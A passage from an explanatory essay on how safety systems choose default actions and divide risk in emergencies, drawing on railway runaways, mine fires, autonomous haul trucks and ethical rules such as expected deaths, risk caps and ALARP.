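This is less than a fifth of the figure for discharging at once. The delay would be worthwhile unless those 30 seconds caused more than about 0.2 extra deaths per real fire, which is two-thirds of the harm from leaving the fire alone. A spray of burning fuel might grow that fast, but a smouldering cable would not.

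A lockout can reduce expected deaths further. If workers close the valve whenever they enter and reopen it whenever they leave, the gas never kills anyone, and the room is unprotected only 5% of the time. That leaves 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 expected deaths per alarm.

| Policy | Expected deaths per alarm |
|---|---|
| Never discharge | 0.06 |
| Discharge at once | 0.045 |
| Discharge after a 30-second alarm | 0.0085 |
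| Discharge at once, but lock out the gas while the room is occupied | 0.003 |

But the last figure assumes that workers always remember to reopen the valve. If they often forget, and the room is locked out three-quarters of the time, the expected harm rises to 0.045, the same as with no lockout and no delay. A delay doesn't depend on workers' memory, so a plant where they often forget to reopen valves should rely more on the delay.

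The rule counts every death equally, whether the fire or the gas causes it. Some people would object to killing a maintenance worker with gas to protect others from a fire that is probably not real, even if doing so lowers the expected number of deaths. The rule also leaves out longer-term effects, such as workers disabling a system they fear. Needless discharges make that more likely, and their number depends partly on the detectors' voting logic. Still, the rule requires a designer to estimate the harm done by the safety action, and the calculation of a safety integrity level leaves that harm out.

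### Mine trucks that lose contact

An autonomous haul truck uses a radio network to receive the positions of other vehicles and permission to use each stretch of road. If the network fails, the truck usually stops by default, because it might otherwise hit a vehicle beyond the range of its own sensors.

A stopped autonomous truck can still endanger people if it blocks a road or stands on a slope. Somebody may have to drive out to it, climb aboard, and restart it or move it manually. Mines normally keep people away from autonomous trucks, so recovering one sends workers into an area that would otherwise be almost empty. A single network fault may stop many trucks at once, and some could start moving again when the signal returns. A near miss occurred in Western Australia during the recovery of trucks that had stopped after losing communications.

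Stopping a truck that has lost its network ends the risk of driving without it, which grows every second, but adds the one-time risk of a recovery. Suppose driving without the network has a one-in-a-million chance per second of causing a fatal collision, and each recovery has a 1 in 50,000 chance of killing someone. Twenty seconds of driving is then as dangerous as one recovery, so stopping at once is safer only if the network stays down for longer than that.

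The system usually can't tell at the start how long a fault will last. One solution is for the truck to keep driving for 20 seconds and stop if the fault hasn't cleared. If the fault clears in that time, the truck avoids an unnecessary recovery. Otherwise, the total risk is that of the 20 seconds of driving plus the recovery, which is twice the risk of stopping at once, however long the fault lasts. A mine where faults nearly always last for hours should have its trucks stop immediately.

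This calculation treats every second of driving as equally dangerous, which is unrealistic. A truck approaching a junction should stop sooner than one on an empty straight. A truck can also slow down until it can stop within its radar range. If that cut the risk per second to a tenth, the truck could keep going for 200 seconds before the total risk equalled that of a recovery.

### How can designers avoid harmful defaults?

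The best remedy is usually to change the system so that its default action no longer endangers anyone. Engineers can protect some rooms with water mist or with gas mixtures that people can breathe for a short time. They can put fire-pump intakes where divers don't work, or let a controller restart a stopped truck remotely. In a tunnel with two tubes joined by passages every 500 metres, a stopped train is never more than about 250 metres from a way out, unless the fire blocks the nearest one.

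These changes cost least before the plant or tunnel is built. The European Commission doesn't require railways to rebuild existing tunnels, and its list of requirements for upgraded tunnels leaves out the spacing of exits and rescue points. It justifies running new category B trains through old tunnels by arguing that these trains are safer in a fire than older ones. In a tunnel with few exits, passengers therefore depend even more on the train's ability to keep moving.

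Where the conflict remains, the default can depend on context. For example, EU rules treat a passenger alarm differently at a platform and on the open line. Such a default relies on accurate information about the context, so a train has to detect when it is leaving a platform, and designers have to decide what it should do when that detection fails.

They also have to choose which fact the setting should depend on. On Piper Alpha it depended on whether any diver was in the water, which was easy to know but was true for far too many hours. Whether a diver was within five metres of an intake was the better test, but someone had to track each diver to apply it. The simpler test is still preferable if nobody can be relied on to apply the better one.

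Staged action starts with something that does little harm, such as a warning or a reduction in speed, and moves to the drastic step only if the danger continues. The ten seconds for the train driver and the 30 seconds before a gas discharge are examples. Staged action works when the danger develops slowly enough. In the venting example, the 50 seconds to spare were enough to sound an alarm and give the two workers a chance to run. If the pressure rose so fast that only five seconds remained, the alarm would do little good and the delay might let the vessel burst.

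Continuing to operate in degraded form is the best choice when stopping itself creates the danger, as in the tunnel. This is more demanding than stopping because the equipment has to survive the emergency. That includes lighting as well as brakes and motors, and EU rules require at least half of the emergency lighting in carriages away from the fire to last for 20 minutes. Continued operation also needs a definite end, such as the next rescue point, because otherwise the system has only postponed the choice. The system then has to stay safe once it reaches that end. A stationary train is safe only while its brakes hold, and the brakes of one ore train released after 60 minutes.

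Several of these remedies temporarily switch off or weaken a protection, and such arrangements tend to become permanent, as happened with the pumps on Piper Alpha. EUR-Lex's text on passenger alarms has a useful precaution against this. If the crew have switched off the alarm system, the driver's cab must show this continuously, and the train no longer meets the minimum requirements for safety. A control room could have a similar indicator for a fire pump on manual or a closed lockout valve, with a time limit after which someone has to renew the override or restore the protection.

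## What happened when controllers had to choose who would be endangered?

When an emergency goes beyond what the designers provided for, the people on duty have to choose who will be endangered. A railway controller who can't stop a runaway train can often still decide where it goes. Mine supervisors can likewise use doors and fans to direct smoke towards one group of workers or another. Official investigations of several such emergencies recorded what the controllers knew and when.

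### Commerce, California, 2003

On 20 June 2003, two Union Pacific railroad crews were exchanging 31 freight cars, mostly loaded with lumber, on a siding at Montclair, east of Los Angeles. One crew uncoupled its locomotives, which applied the cars' air brakes. The other crew then released those brakes to prepare the cars for sorting. Nobody had set the handbrakes, although company rules required it, and the cars began to roll downhill. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Railroad Accident Brief* (2004) reconstructs the next 25 minutes.

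At about 11:33 an engineer phoned the train dispatcher, reached voicemail and switched to the emergency radio channel. A minute later the cars, weighing 3,881 tons, rolled onto the main line towards Los Angeles. The line ran mostly downhill, at a gradient of up to 1%, but the dispatching staff didn't know the gradient or how many cars were loose, and they expected the cars to slow to a stop.

Between 11:40 and 11:42 a manager asked the chief dispatcher whether to send a locomotive after the cars. The chief dispatcher feared a collision and said to wait. The chief dispatcher also didn't know which way the line sloped, so had a switch changed at Montclair to keep the cars from rolling back into the yard. Police in Pomona then reported cars without a locomotive passing a road crossing, and the manager told the East Los Angeles yard to have trains in the area stop and clear the main track.

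At 11:47 the chief dispatcher asked whether House Track No. 4, a side track in the City of Commerce, was empty. It was, and at 11:50 the chief dispatcher chose it, saying "there's no place else to go". A superintendent agreed a minute later. Estimates of the cars' speed arrived only after that. A track worker put it at 50 or 60 mph at 11:52, and a trackside detector broadcast a reading of 86 mph at 11:54. The speed limit for turning onto House Track No. 4 was 15 mph.

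The cars reached the switch at 11:58, and 28 of them derailed. The first six stayed on the railroad's land, but four others left it and hit houses. The derailment destroyed three homes, damaged five and caused minor injuries to 13 people. Nobody in the dispatching office had warned the local authorities.

The crew had only about a minute to stop the cars safely. The NTSB's lead investigator said in the Los Angeles Times' *Rail Yard Was Only Shot to Stop Runaway Train* that coupling a locomotive to the cars inside the yard would have been fine, but trying it later would have been "a death wish". One engineer set off after the cars but was stopped by a signal at the end of the siding, which was probably red because the runaway cars were already on the track ahead.

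### Where could the cars have gone?

The NTSB describes six options, each of which put someone in danger:

| Option | Who would have been in danger |
|---|---|
| Chase the cars with a locomotive | The locomotive's crew |
| Divert them to a branch line at milepost 11.4 | People on the freight, Amtrak and Metrolink trains using two tracks that the branch crosses |
| Switch them to No. 2 main track near milepost 7.1 | The crew of a 93-car train carrying liquefied petroleum gas and chlorine residue, and anyone nearby |
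| Switch them to No. 3 main track near milepost 7.1 | A Union Pacific switching crew and, if the crew had not been there, people near a fuel storage facility |
| Leave them on No. 1 main track | Passengers on a Metrolink train, and people in and around the Los Angeles yard |
| Send them towards House Track No. 4 | Residents beside the railway |

The chief dispatcher told investigators that House Track No. 4 seemed best because four tracks ran side by side there, which gave the cars a wide strip of railroad land to derail on. That reasoning had some merit, since most of the derailed cars didn't hit houses, but the strip wasn't wide enough to contain all of them at that speed.

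Some railroad workers thought the cars should have been diverted four miles earlier, towards Santa Fe Springs, where fewer people lived. That route was probably the branch line in the table. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue*, Union Pacific replied that the rail yard there held hazardous materials and fuel containers, so a derailment could have affected far more people.

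The table lists the dangers at that moment, but a warning could have reduced some of them. As the cars approached, a 53-car train was crossing from one main track to another at milepost 7.4. Its crew cleared the crossover, stopped, and told the dispatcher they would get off and move away from the track. If warned, the switching crew on No. 3 main track could perhaps have moved away too, which would have left the fuel storage facility as the main objection to that route.

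Another option is to put locomotives in the path of runaway cars. Railroad staff did this in 1990, when 14 cars escaped from a yard in the City of Industry and rolled eight miles before hitting three locomotives. According to the Los Angeles Times, nobody was hurt, but nine cars derailed and seven homes were damaged. This method requires locomotives in the right place and enough time for their crews to get out, and it may not protect people living near the track.

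### Did the dispatchers expect a derailment?

Three days after the accident, Union Pacific told the Los Angeles Times that the dispatchers had thought the cars were moving slowly enough to take the side track without derailing. According to the company, they learned the true speed only two or three minutes before the derailment, too late to change the switch back. Ten months later, the NTSB found that the managers knew the cars would probably derail.

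If Union Pacific was right, the dispatchers mistakenly believed they had found a safe option. But if the NTSB was right, they knowingly accepted a derailment next to people's homes and had eight minutes to warn the residents.

The NTSB's version is more convincing. Its investigators interviewed the staff, and a wide strip of land would be a reason to choose a place only if a derailment seemed likely. But the chief dispatcher gave that reason afterward, and the decision came before anyone had reported a speed to the office. The dispatchers may have expected a derailment while still hoping the cars would stop first, as a Union Pacific spokesman suggested.

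### How one wrong distance can reverse the ranking

When the chief dispatcher made the decision, the managers believed the Metrolink train was about 2 miles beyond Commerce, but it was actually about 13 miles beyond. At 90 mph, the runaway cars would have covered 2 miles in 80 seconds and 13 miles in almost nine minutes. Including the eight minutes before the cars reached Commerce, the passengers would have had about 9 minutes to get clear at the assumed distance and 17 at the actual one. The longer distance would also have given the cars more chances to slow down or derail.

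Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the decision. Suppose that sending the cars towards House Track No. 4 has a 50% chance of hitting occupied homes, and that four people die if it does, so the expected deaths are 0.5 × 4 = 2. Suppose also that if the cars stay on No. 1 main track, they kill 20 people if they hit the Metrolink train. If they miss it, they derail somewhere in Los Angeles and kill one person on average.

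With the train 2 miles away, suppose there is a 30% chance of hitting it with passengers still on board:

(0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 1) = 6.7 expected deaths

With the train 13 miles away, suppose the chance falls to 1%:

(0.01 × 20) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.19 expected deaths

So House Track No. 4 is a much better choice if the train is 2 miles away, but a worse one if it is 13 miles away. The ranking changes when the chance of hitting the train falls below about 5%.

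A warning to residents could change the ranking again. If police evacuated two-thirds of the people at risk, expected deaths at House Track No. 4 would fall from 2 to 0.67.

| Option | Train 2 miles away | Train 13 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| House Track No. 4, no warning | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| House Track No. 4, residents warned | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No. 1 main track | 6.7 | 1.19 |

With a warning, House Track No. 4 is the best option at either distance. Not calling the police could therefore have mattered as much as getting the distance wrong.

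The dispatchers may still have chosen correctly, because these figures depend on a guess that a derailment in Los Angeles would kill one person on average. If it would kill two, leaving the cars on the main track leads to 2.18 expected deaths even with the train 13 miles away, and House Track No. 4 is still slightly better. Union Pacific had reason to fear the higher toll, because the cars were heading for Redondo Junction, where freight, Amtrak and Metrolink lines meet. The absence of deaths at Commerce doesn't prove that the dispatchers were right, since one outcome is weak evidence about the risk.

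The calculation helps identify which facts are worth checking. If the dispatchers had thought there was a 20% chance that the train was really 13 miles away, then without checking they would have chosen House Track No. 4 and accepted 2 expected deaths. If they had checked first, they would have switched to the main track in the one case out of five where it was better, for an average of (0.8 × 2) + (0.2 × 1.19) = 1.84 expected deaths. The check would save 0.16 expected deaths, so it would be worth making if the delay added fewer than that. A radio call to the Metrolink train might have taken a minute, and the dispatcher couldn't set the switches for House Track No. 4 until the 53-car train had cleared them anyway.

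### Pilbara, Western Australia, 2018

On 5 November 2018 a loaded iron ore train belonging to the mining company BHP ran away in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The train weighed 42,500 tonnes and was almost 3 km long. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau explained the cause in *Runaway and derailment of loaded ore train M02712* (2022).

Conventional train brakes apply when compressed air escapes from a pipe running the length of the train. BHP had added an electronic system that sent brake commands through a cable and left the pipe full. At 03:38 a connector in the cable separated. Devices on the cars detected the loss of communication and applied the emergency brakes. The train stopped on a 1.5% downhill slope.

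The devices beyond the break were now running on batteries. Following an industry standard, they were designed to switch off after 60 minutes to save power, returning control of the brakes to the air pipe. Because the pipe was still full, this would release the brakes. The driver could have prevented this by moving the brake handle to a position that emptied the pipe. The driver left the cab at 03:53 without doing so and began setting handbrakes on the cars one by one. The ATSB found that BHP relied on drivers to remember this step and hadn't clearly explained why it mattered. A maintenance crew sent to help went to the wrong train.

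At 04:38 the brakes released on most of the cars, and the train rolled away with nobody on board. Its automatic train protection system detected the movement and sent an electronic command to apply the brakes. It sent the command again when the train passed a red signal and when it went too fast. None of these commands had any effect, because they couldn't cross the broken connection and the cars in front of the break already had their brakes on. The system also had no way to empty the air pipe.

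The runaway's driver had slipped when the train moved and knocked the radio off its channel, so the first report came at 04:44 from the driver of a train stopped on the adjacent track. The runaway's driver called two minutes later. The controllers told the drivers of three trains further along the line to stop, get off and move to a safe place. The runaway reached 162 km/h, and it passed one of the three stopped trains at about 130 km/h.

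At 05:20 the controllers set the switches at Turner to send the runaway onto the adjacent track, knowing it was going too fast to stay on the rails. It derailed there at 05:26 at 144 km/h. The crash destroyed 245 ore cars, two locomotives and 2 km of track, but injured nobody.

The point they chose was about 11 km past one of the stopped trains and short of the other two. With the drivers on foot and clear of the track, the derailment threatened mainly equipment, so the controllers no longer had to choose which people to endanger. They had 34 minutes between the driver's call and setting the switches, twice as long as the dispatchers at Commerce had between the first report and their decision. They also had no row of houses to consider. The response still had gaps. The train went over a level crossing at about 128 km/h, and the ATSB found that BHP's procedures didn't ensure that connecting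 railways received a warning.

### Devonport, Tasmania, 2018

Six weeks earlier, on 21 September 2018, a cement train had run away from a loading facility at Railton, in Tasmania, after its remote control stopped responding. The driver, who was standing outside the train, phoned the control centre of the railway company, TasRail, at 08:48.

Staff thought a rising gradient might stop the train before Devonport, but they planned in case it didn't. According to ATSB's *Runaway and derailment of TasRail freight train no. 604* (2022), the main line continued through Devonport over several level crossings. At 08:52 a manager told a worker in Devonport Yard to set the switches to send the train off the main line into a dead-end siding. The manager then had the worker warn nearby businesses to evacuate. The control centre called the police before 08:54, while another manager followed the train's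 speed and position by GPS.

The train hit the end of the siding at 09:09 and slid about 60 metres into a park. Flying pieces of fence struck two pedestrians, causing minor injuries. They had heard police sirens, looked up and started to move away, so the sirens may have saved their lives.

ATSB's *System safety in focus following Devonport cement train runaway and derailment* (2022), a summary for the public, describes the train as diverted "away from public areas". The diversion did keep the train away from the level crossings, but the train came to rest in a public area. The diversion transferred risk from road users and others along the main line to people near the end of the siding. The transfer was probably a good one, but according to the full investigation, success was "not assured" because TasRail relied on its staff's experience and had no detailed checklist for a runaway.

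### Who gets the smoke in a mine fire?

Smoke in a mine, unlike a runaway train, can reach several groups of people at once. On 2 May 1972 a fire broke out in the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho with 173 men underground. Carbon monoxide killed 91 of them.

Fresh air entered through the main shaft and travelled along two tunnels, the 3100 and 3700 levels, named for their depth in feet. The tunnels led about a mile east to a second shaft, which went down to the working areas. Booster fans helped move used air back along the 3400 level. When the fire burned through a wooden barrier, smoke from the 3400 level poured into the fresh air on the 3700 level, and the fans kept recirculating it.

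Supervisors decided to hoist everyone up the second shaft and send them out along the 3100 level. At about noon, miners closed a fire door on the 3700 level, as the mine's fire plan required. This pushed more fresh air along the 3100 level but left less to dilute the smoke going down to the men below. Pritchard, in *Validation of the Ventgraph program for use in metal/non-metal mines*, later simulated the alternatives:

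| Fire doors | Carbon monoxide on the 3100 escape route | Carbon monoxide in the lower mine |
|---|---|---|
| 3700 level closed (the actual choice) | Baseline | Baseline |
| Both open | Almost 70% higher | 40% lower |
| 3100 level closed instead | More than doubled | Lower |

The door therefore moved risk between the men escaping and those still waiting below. Pritchard judged that closing it on the 3700 level was correct, because the evacuation depended on the 3100 level. The operator of the only working hoist was also on the 3100 level, so the men below needed the air there to stay breathable too. The hoist operator was overcome at about 13:00, and nobody else came up. The only two men rescued later had survived in the lower mine, in a small flow of fresh air from a borehole.

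At about 12:30 two electricians went to the 3400 level and asked by telephone for permission to stop the booster fans. Several people heard the request, but according to the United States Mine Rescue Association's *Sunshine Mine Fire*, "a decision was never received". *The Sunshine Mine Fire Disaster, May 2, 1972* (Launhardt, 2022), an account by the mine's safety engineer at the time, adds that both men died waiting.

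*Final Report of Major Mine Fire Disaster*, the official investigation by Jarrett, Brake and colleagues, found that the senior managers were at a shareholders' meeting 45 miles away and had left nobody in overall charge. Individual supervisors were reluctant to make a decision as serious as stopping the fans.

They had some reason to hesitate. Pritchard notes that the fans shared a power supply with the hoist, so cutting the power from elsewhere would have ended the evacuation. But the two electricians were at the fans and could have switched them off there. In the simulation, stopping the fans at 12:35 cleared most of the 3100 level in less than 15 minutes and eventually improved the air lower down, but this would have been too late for many of the men near the hoist. Pritchard adjusted the simulated fire until the smoke arrived when witnesses had seen it, so the results are plausible reconstructions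 and not independent evidence.

Stopping the fans would probably have helped both groups, but reversing a fan can cut one group off. The fan at the Cherry coal mine in Illinois normally blew fresh air down the escape shaft. During a 1909 fire that killed 259 people, someone had the fan reversed at about 14:00, apparently to keep the main shaft open, according to *The Cherry Mine Disaster of 1909* (Aldrich, 1997). The Illinois Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Report on the Cherry Mine Disaster* (1910) found that this drew flames up the escape shaft and closed the only way out for the men on the lowest level. One worker was halfway up the stairs when the air stopped. Within about a minute and a half it began flowing the other way, and the smoke caught up with him before he got out. The flames soon disabled the fan, so the men using the main shaft gained little.

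### What would automation have improved?

Automation could have supplied the information missing at Commerce, which was the cars' speed. The signalling system recorded the cars entering the main line at 11:34, and the Los Angeles Times reported that police saw them about four miles down the track at 11:41. Their average speed was therefore about 34 mph, more than twice the limit for turning onto House Track No. 4, and the chief dispatcher didn't choose that track until nine minutes later. The NTSB later used times and distances between signalling points to calculate that the cars had reached 95 mph. Software could do the same calculation as each signal changed, and with a map of the gradients it could predict whether the cars would stop.

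Union Pacific's own remedy was simpler. It put a gradient chart on every dispatcher's desk, introduced runaway drills and gave staff a flowchart to follow. These measures help dispatchers who don't know the slope, but someone still has to read the chart and estimate the train's speed.

Satellite positioning could have corrected the distance to the Metrolink train, as long as the dispatchers could see the other company's data. At Devonport, the staff had the runaway's live position, though one manager had to read it in a separate room and pass it on by word of mouth. A computer could also show when each option would expire. At Commerce, the branch line stopped being an option at about 11:56, when the cars passed milepost 11.4.

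Automation would probably have helped most with warnings. The cars at Commerce went through 25 road crossings, and a computer could have sent the police an expected arrival time for each within seconds. It could also have alerted the fire department in Commerce as soon as the chief dispatcher picked House Track No. 4. A warning sent on weak evidence may prove needless, but a needless warning usually does much less harm than a needless derailment. Union Pacific's new procedures require staff to notify local emergency services promptly.

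Better information wouldn't have enabled anyone to stop the cars. Automatic train protection normally works through a train's locomotive, and the cars at Commerce had no locomotive. In the Pilbara, the equipment correctly detected that the train was rolling away, had passed a red signal and was going too fast, but it couldn't apply the brakes. The most reliable remedies were mechanical. On storage sidings with a gradient of 0.5% or more, Union Pacific installed devices that derail escaping cars at low speed, and TasRail installed a similar device at Railton.

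An automated system can also act on a wrong fact faster than a person can. If told that the Metrolink train was 2 miles away, a program using the invented numbers would have chosen House Track No. 4 at once and shown a large margin in favour of that track. It would need to know how old each position report was and check any fact that could reverse the ranking. Some of the most important numbers would still have been guesses, such as how many people were at home in Commerce at noon on a Friday. Even accurate numbers wouldn't have settled the ethical question of whether residents with no part in the railway's operations should bear a risk to protect its passengers.

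The Sunshine Mine had automatic fire doors on its 3100 and 3700 levels. They could close within 45 seconds of detecting carbon monoxide, after a warning light and whistle. Jarrett and colleagues explain that the company had installed them to protect workers from a fire in the main shaft. In 1972 the fire was on the other side of the doors, and both tunnels were carrying fresh air towards the men. If smoke had reached the sensors and closed both doors, the system would have cut off most of the mine's fresh air while working as designed.

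## By what rule should harm be divided among people?

The dispatchers at Commerce chose whom to endanger without having to state a rule, but an automated system needs one before the emergency starts. Menon and Alexander (2018) suggest in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that this may raise the standard the public expects. People forgive a driver who makes the wrong choice in a split second, but they may expect more of an engineer who has months to think about it.

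The venting case, with invented numbers, can test the main candidate rules. The pressure in the vessel has passed its limit, and there is no time to move anyone. If the vent opens, the vessel is safe, but each of the two workers at the outlet has a 30% chance of dying. If the vent stays shut, there is a 1% chance that the vessel bursts and kills 100 people in and around the plant. The outlet is at the end of a long pipe, so a burst wouldn't hurt the two workers.

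- Vent open: 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 expected deaths
- Vent shut: 0.01 × 100 = 1.0 expected deaths

### Minimise expected deaths

The earlier carbon dioxide calculation used this rule. Under it, the AI opens the vent, and would keep it shut only if the chance of a burst were below 0.6%. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *consequentialist*, because it judges an action only by its outcomes.

The averages don't show how likely it is that anyone will die. With the vent shut, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies. With it open, the chance that at least one worker dies is 1 − (0.7 × 0.7), or 51%, if the two workers' fates are independent. Under the rule, the AI would therefore open the vent and probably kill someone, even though keeping it shut would almost certainly kill nobody. It would also expose two people to a 30% risk each to spare 100 others a 1% risk each. Menon and Alexander point out that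 consequentialism takes no account of who is responsible for a risk or whether the people exposed agreed to it.

A defender of the rule would judge it as a policy, before anyone knows who will be standing where. Over 1,000 such emergencies, opening the vent kills about 600 people and keeping it shut kills about 1,000. Someone equally likely to be any of the 102 people has a 0.59% risk of dying in each emergency with the vent open and a 0.98% risk with it shut, so they have a selfish reason to want it open. This argument is good if staff take turns at the outlet, but much weaker if the same contractors always work there, because they bear nearly all the risk and get little of the benefit.

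### Cap the risk to any one person

A cap on each person's risk rules out protecting a large group by putting a few people in extreme danger. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the limit of tolerable risk at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

These limits cannot be used to choose between the options in an emergency because both options exceed them. A 30% risk is 300 times the workers' yearly limit, and a 1% risk is ten times it. A higher cap for emergencies has some precedent. HSE accepts that rescuers may briefly face risks that would otherwise be intolerable, and its guidance on radiation emergencies normally accepts doses of up to 100 millisieverts. That is five times the annual limit for radiation workers, which the University of Glasgow traces to the 1 in 1,000 figure. If risk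 rises in proportion to dose, 100 millisieverts carries a roughly 0.4% risk of death, so even this cap would rule out both options.

One variant always gives an answer, by picking the option that is least dangerous for whoever is worst off. Here it would keep the vent shut, because a 1% risk is lower than a 30% risk. But it ignores how many people are in danger. Hardly anyone would accept a rule that keeps the vent shut until the chance of a burst reaches 30%, when the expected deaths would be 30 with the vent shut and 0.6 with it open.

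A cap works better in planning, where a company that exceeds it can still change the plant. Suppose this emergency happens once a century and each worker spends 1% of the year at the outlet. If the vent always opens, a worker's yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.3, or about 1 in 33,000. If it always stays shut, a neighbour who never leaves home has a yearly risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, which equals the public limit. So protecting the worst-off person favours opening the vent when risk is averaged over a year, but keeping it shut when risk is measured during the emergency. Designers who adopt a cap have to state which period it covers.

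### Give extra weight to large accidents

HSE believes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each, and that safety decisions should reflect this. In a 2001 document, it proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site is intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once every 5,000 years.

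British railways once put a figure on the extra weight. According to Hansard (2002), the record of Parliament, the transport department valued preventing a death at £1.14 million, while the rail industry used £3.46 million (in slightly later prices) for accidents with multiple deaths or where risks were close to intolerable. If each death in a burst counts as three, the margin in favour of opening the vent widens to 3.0 against 0.6.

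This rule can increase expected deaths when the burst is less likely. At a probability of 0.4%, keeping the vent shut leads to 0.4 expected deaths, fewer than the 0.6 from opening it. But the weighted figure for keeping it shut is 1.2, so the rule requires opening the vent, and on average more people die. Regulators have had doubts about such weighting too. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, told inspectors of major-hazard sites to prefer unweighted expected deaths because research had questioned explicit weighting. ORR, Britain's rail regulator, tells companies that the political reaction to accidents with multiple deaths is a matter for government, so they needn't consider it.

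Supporters can reply that a disaster does harm beyond its death toll. HSE mentions the loss of public confidence in safety arrangements, and a burst that injured hundreds could overwhelm the local hospital. These harms are real, but a designer can estimate them separately, which is less crude than tripling the value of every death.

### Do not redirect harm onto people who were safe

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to prevent an equal harm, which philosophers call the *doctrine of doing and allowing*. Opening the vent would kill workers who were in no danger from the vessel, while keeping it shut would leave an existing danger in place. Someone who holds the doctrine strictly would keep the vent shut no matter how many people a burst would kill. Someone who holds it more moderately might open the vent if that saved at least twice as many people as it killed. Here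 it doesn't, because the 1.0 expected deaths it would prevent are fewer than twice the 0.6 it would cause, but it would if the chance of a burst were above 1.2%.

The related *doctrine of double effect* is more permissive. It allows people to cause harm they foresee but don't intend if the good achieved is large enough, but it forbids harming someone as a means to that good. The workers' deaths would be a side effect, because the vent would relieve the pressure just as well with nobody at the outlet. Industrial equipment almost never works by harming someone, so designers who apply the doctrine would still have to judge whether preventing 1.0 expected deaths justifies causing 0.6.

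The line between doing and allowing is also hard to draw in a machine. Suppose a spring pushes the vent open and the safety system sends a constant signal to hold it shut. Ending the signal then looks like allowing the vent to open, though the same gas reaches the same workers as if the system had opened it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses this problem by formally defining an event as harming someone if it causes an outcome worse for that person than a chosen default. Failing to act can count as a cause. If the default is that nobody near the outlet gets hurt, opening the vent harms the workers. If the default is that the plant's protection works as designed, keeping the vent shut harms the people a burst would kill. Beckers and colleagues regard disagreement about the default as a feature of their definition, because it shows what people are arguing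 about.

We can keep the principle without relying on the wiring by asking who was in danger before the system acted. Beckers and colleagues describe a car that steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, who would otherwise have suffered a much worse crash. That driver was already in danger, but the two workers were not, however the valve is built. This version of the principle seems the most defensible, but nobody has a principled way to choose how many lives should override it.

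### Treat workers and the public differently

Workers at a plant get paid, receive training and know something about its dangers. Neighbours usually have none of these advantages. HSE's yearly limit is ten times higher for workers than for neighbours, which reflects this difference.

HSE set the figures behind that ratio as ceilings on yearly risk, and never proposed that one neighbour's death should count as much as ten workers' deaths. Suppose a designer still uses the ratio as a weight, counting each death of a member of the public as ten workers' deaths. If the two people at the outlet are trained workers and the other 100 are neighbours, the weighted harm is 0.6 with the vent open and 10 with it shut, so the vent opens. If the two are visitors on a tour and the other 100 are workers, the figures are 6 and 1.0, so the vent stays shut.

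Consent is also a weaker justification than it looks. A worker who accepts a job with a yearly risk of 1 in 33,000 hasn't agreed to a 30% risk on a particular afternoon, and may have had few other jobs to choose from. Menon and Alexander add that people exposed to an automated system often don't know the principles that govern its behaviour.

A company can make workers' consent more meaningful by telling them that the vent will open even if they are there, training them to escape, and letting them refuse to work at the outlet during a startup. If it has done none of this, it has little basis for giving their lives less weight.

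### Decide by lot, or by a fixed public rule

A lottery gives everyone a chance of protection when each side has a strong claim to it. If the system tossed a coin, each worker would have a 15% risk of death and each of the other 100 people a 0.5% risk. The expected deaths would be 0.8, which is 0.2 more than with the vent open. A safety function that acts at random would be a particular problem for engineers, because people near the outlet could not know what to prepare for.

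A company can achieve the fairness of a lottery with less harm by sharing out the exposure beforehand. Suppose 20 workers take equal turns at the outlet, two at a time. Each has a 10% chance of being there when the emergency comes, and so a 3% risk of dying. The expected deaths are still 0.6, but the same two people no longer bear all the risk.

The other approach is to publish a fixed rule, such as "the vent opens at 12 bar, whoever is nearby". In *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in self-driving cars, because a machine doesn't understand values such as dignity and can't make ethical decisions. People should therefore decide in advance how to balance road users' competing claims to safety, and the car should only carry out the calculation. One of their examples is a car that always favours the most vulnerable road user in an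 unavoidable collision.

A fixed rule can be wrong in a situation nobody foresaw, and publishing a rule doesn't make it a good one. But people can plan around a rule they know, and they can object to it before it hurts anyone. A public rule can contain any of the principles above, so a company still has to choose between them. The numbers show how much that choice matters:

| Rule | Vent | The answer changes if the chance of a burst is |
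|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Open | Below 0.6% |
| Protect the worst-off person | Shut | Above 30% |
| Count deaths in a burst three times | Open | Below 0.2% |
| Redirect harm only to save twice as many | Shut | Above 1.2% |
| Count public deaths ten times (two workers, 100 neighbours) | Open | Below 0.06% |
| Count public deaths ten times (two visitors, 100 workers) | Shut | Above 6% |

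### What does safety law already settle?

British safety law combines two of these rules. It caps risk at HSE's limits, above which a company must reduce the risk or stop the activity, whatever its benefits. Below those limits, the company must keep the risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which is closer to minimising deaths. HSE usually asks for no further action once the yearly risk of death is below about one in a million. ONR, the nuclear regulator, still puts this framework at the centre of its decisions.

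The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it, and may refuse a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The courts have never said how large the disproportion must be. For risks to workers, HSE inspectors start from a rule of thumb that costs of up to three times the benefits are not grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

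Comparing costs with benefits requires putting a price on preventing a death. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three-quarters of that is for the lost life itself, and the rest covers costs such as lost output.

Suppose the company could pipe the vented gas to a flare, so that it no longer endangered the workers. The emergency happens once a century, the plant has 25 years left, and both workers are at the outlet 1% of the time. The new pipe would prevent 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.6 × 25 = 0.0015 deaths, a benefit worth about £3,400. With a factor of three, the company would have to spend up to about £10,000. If the workers were there 20% of the time, it would have to spend up to about £204,000.

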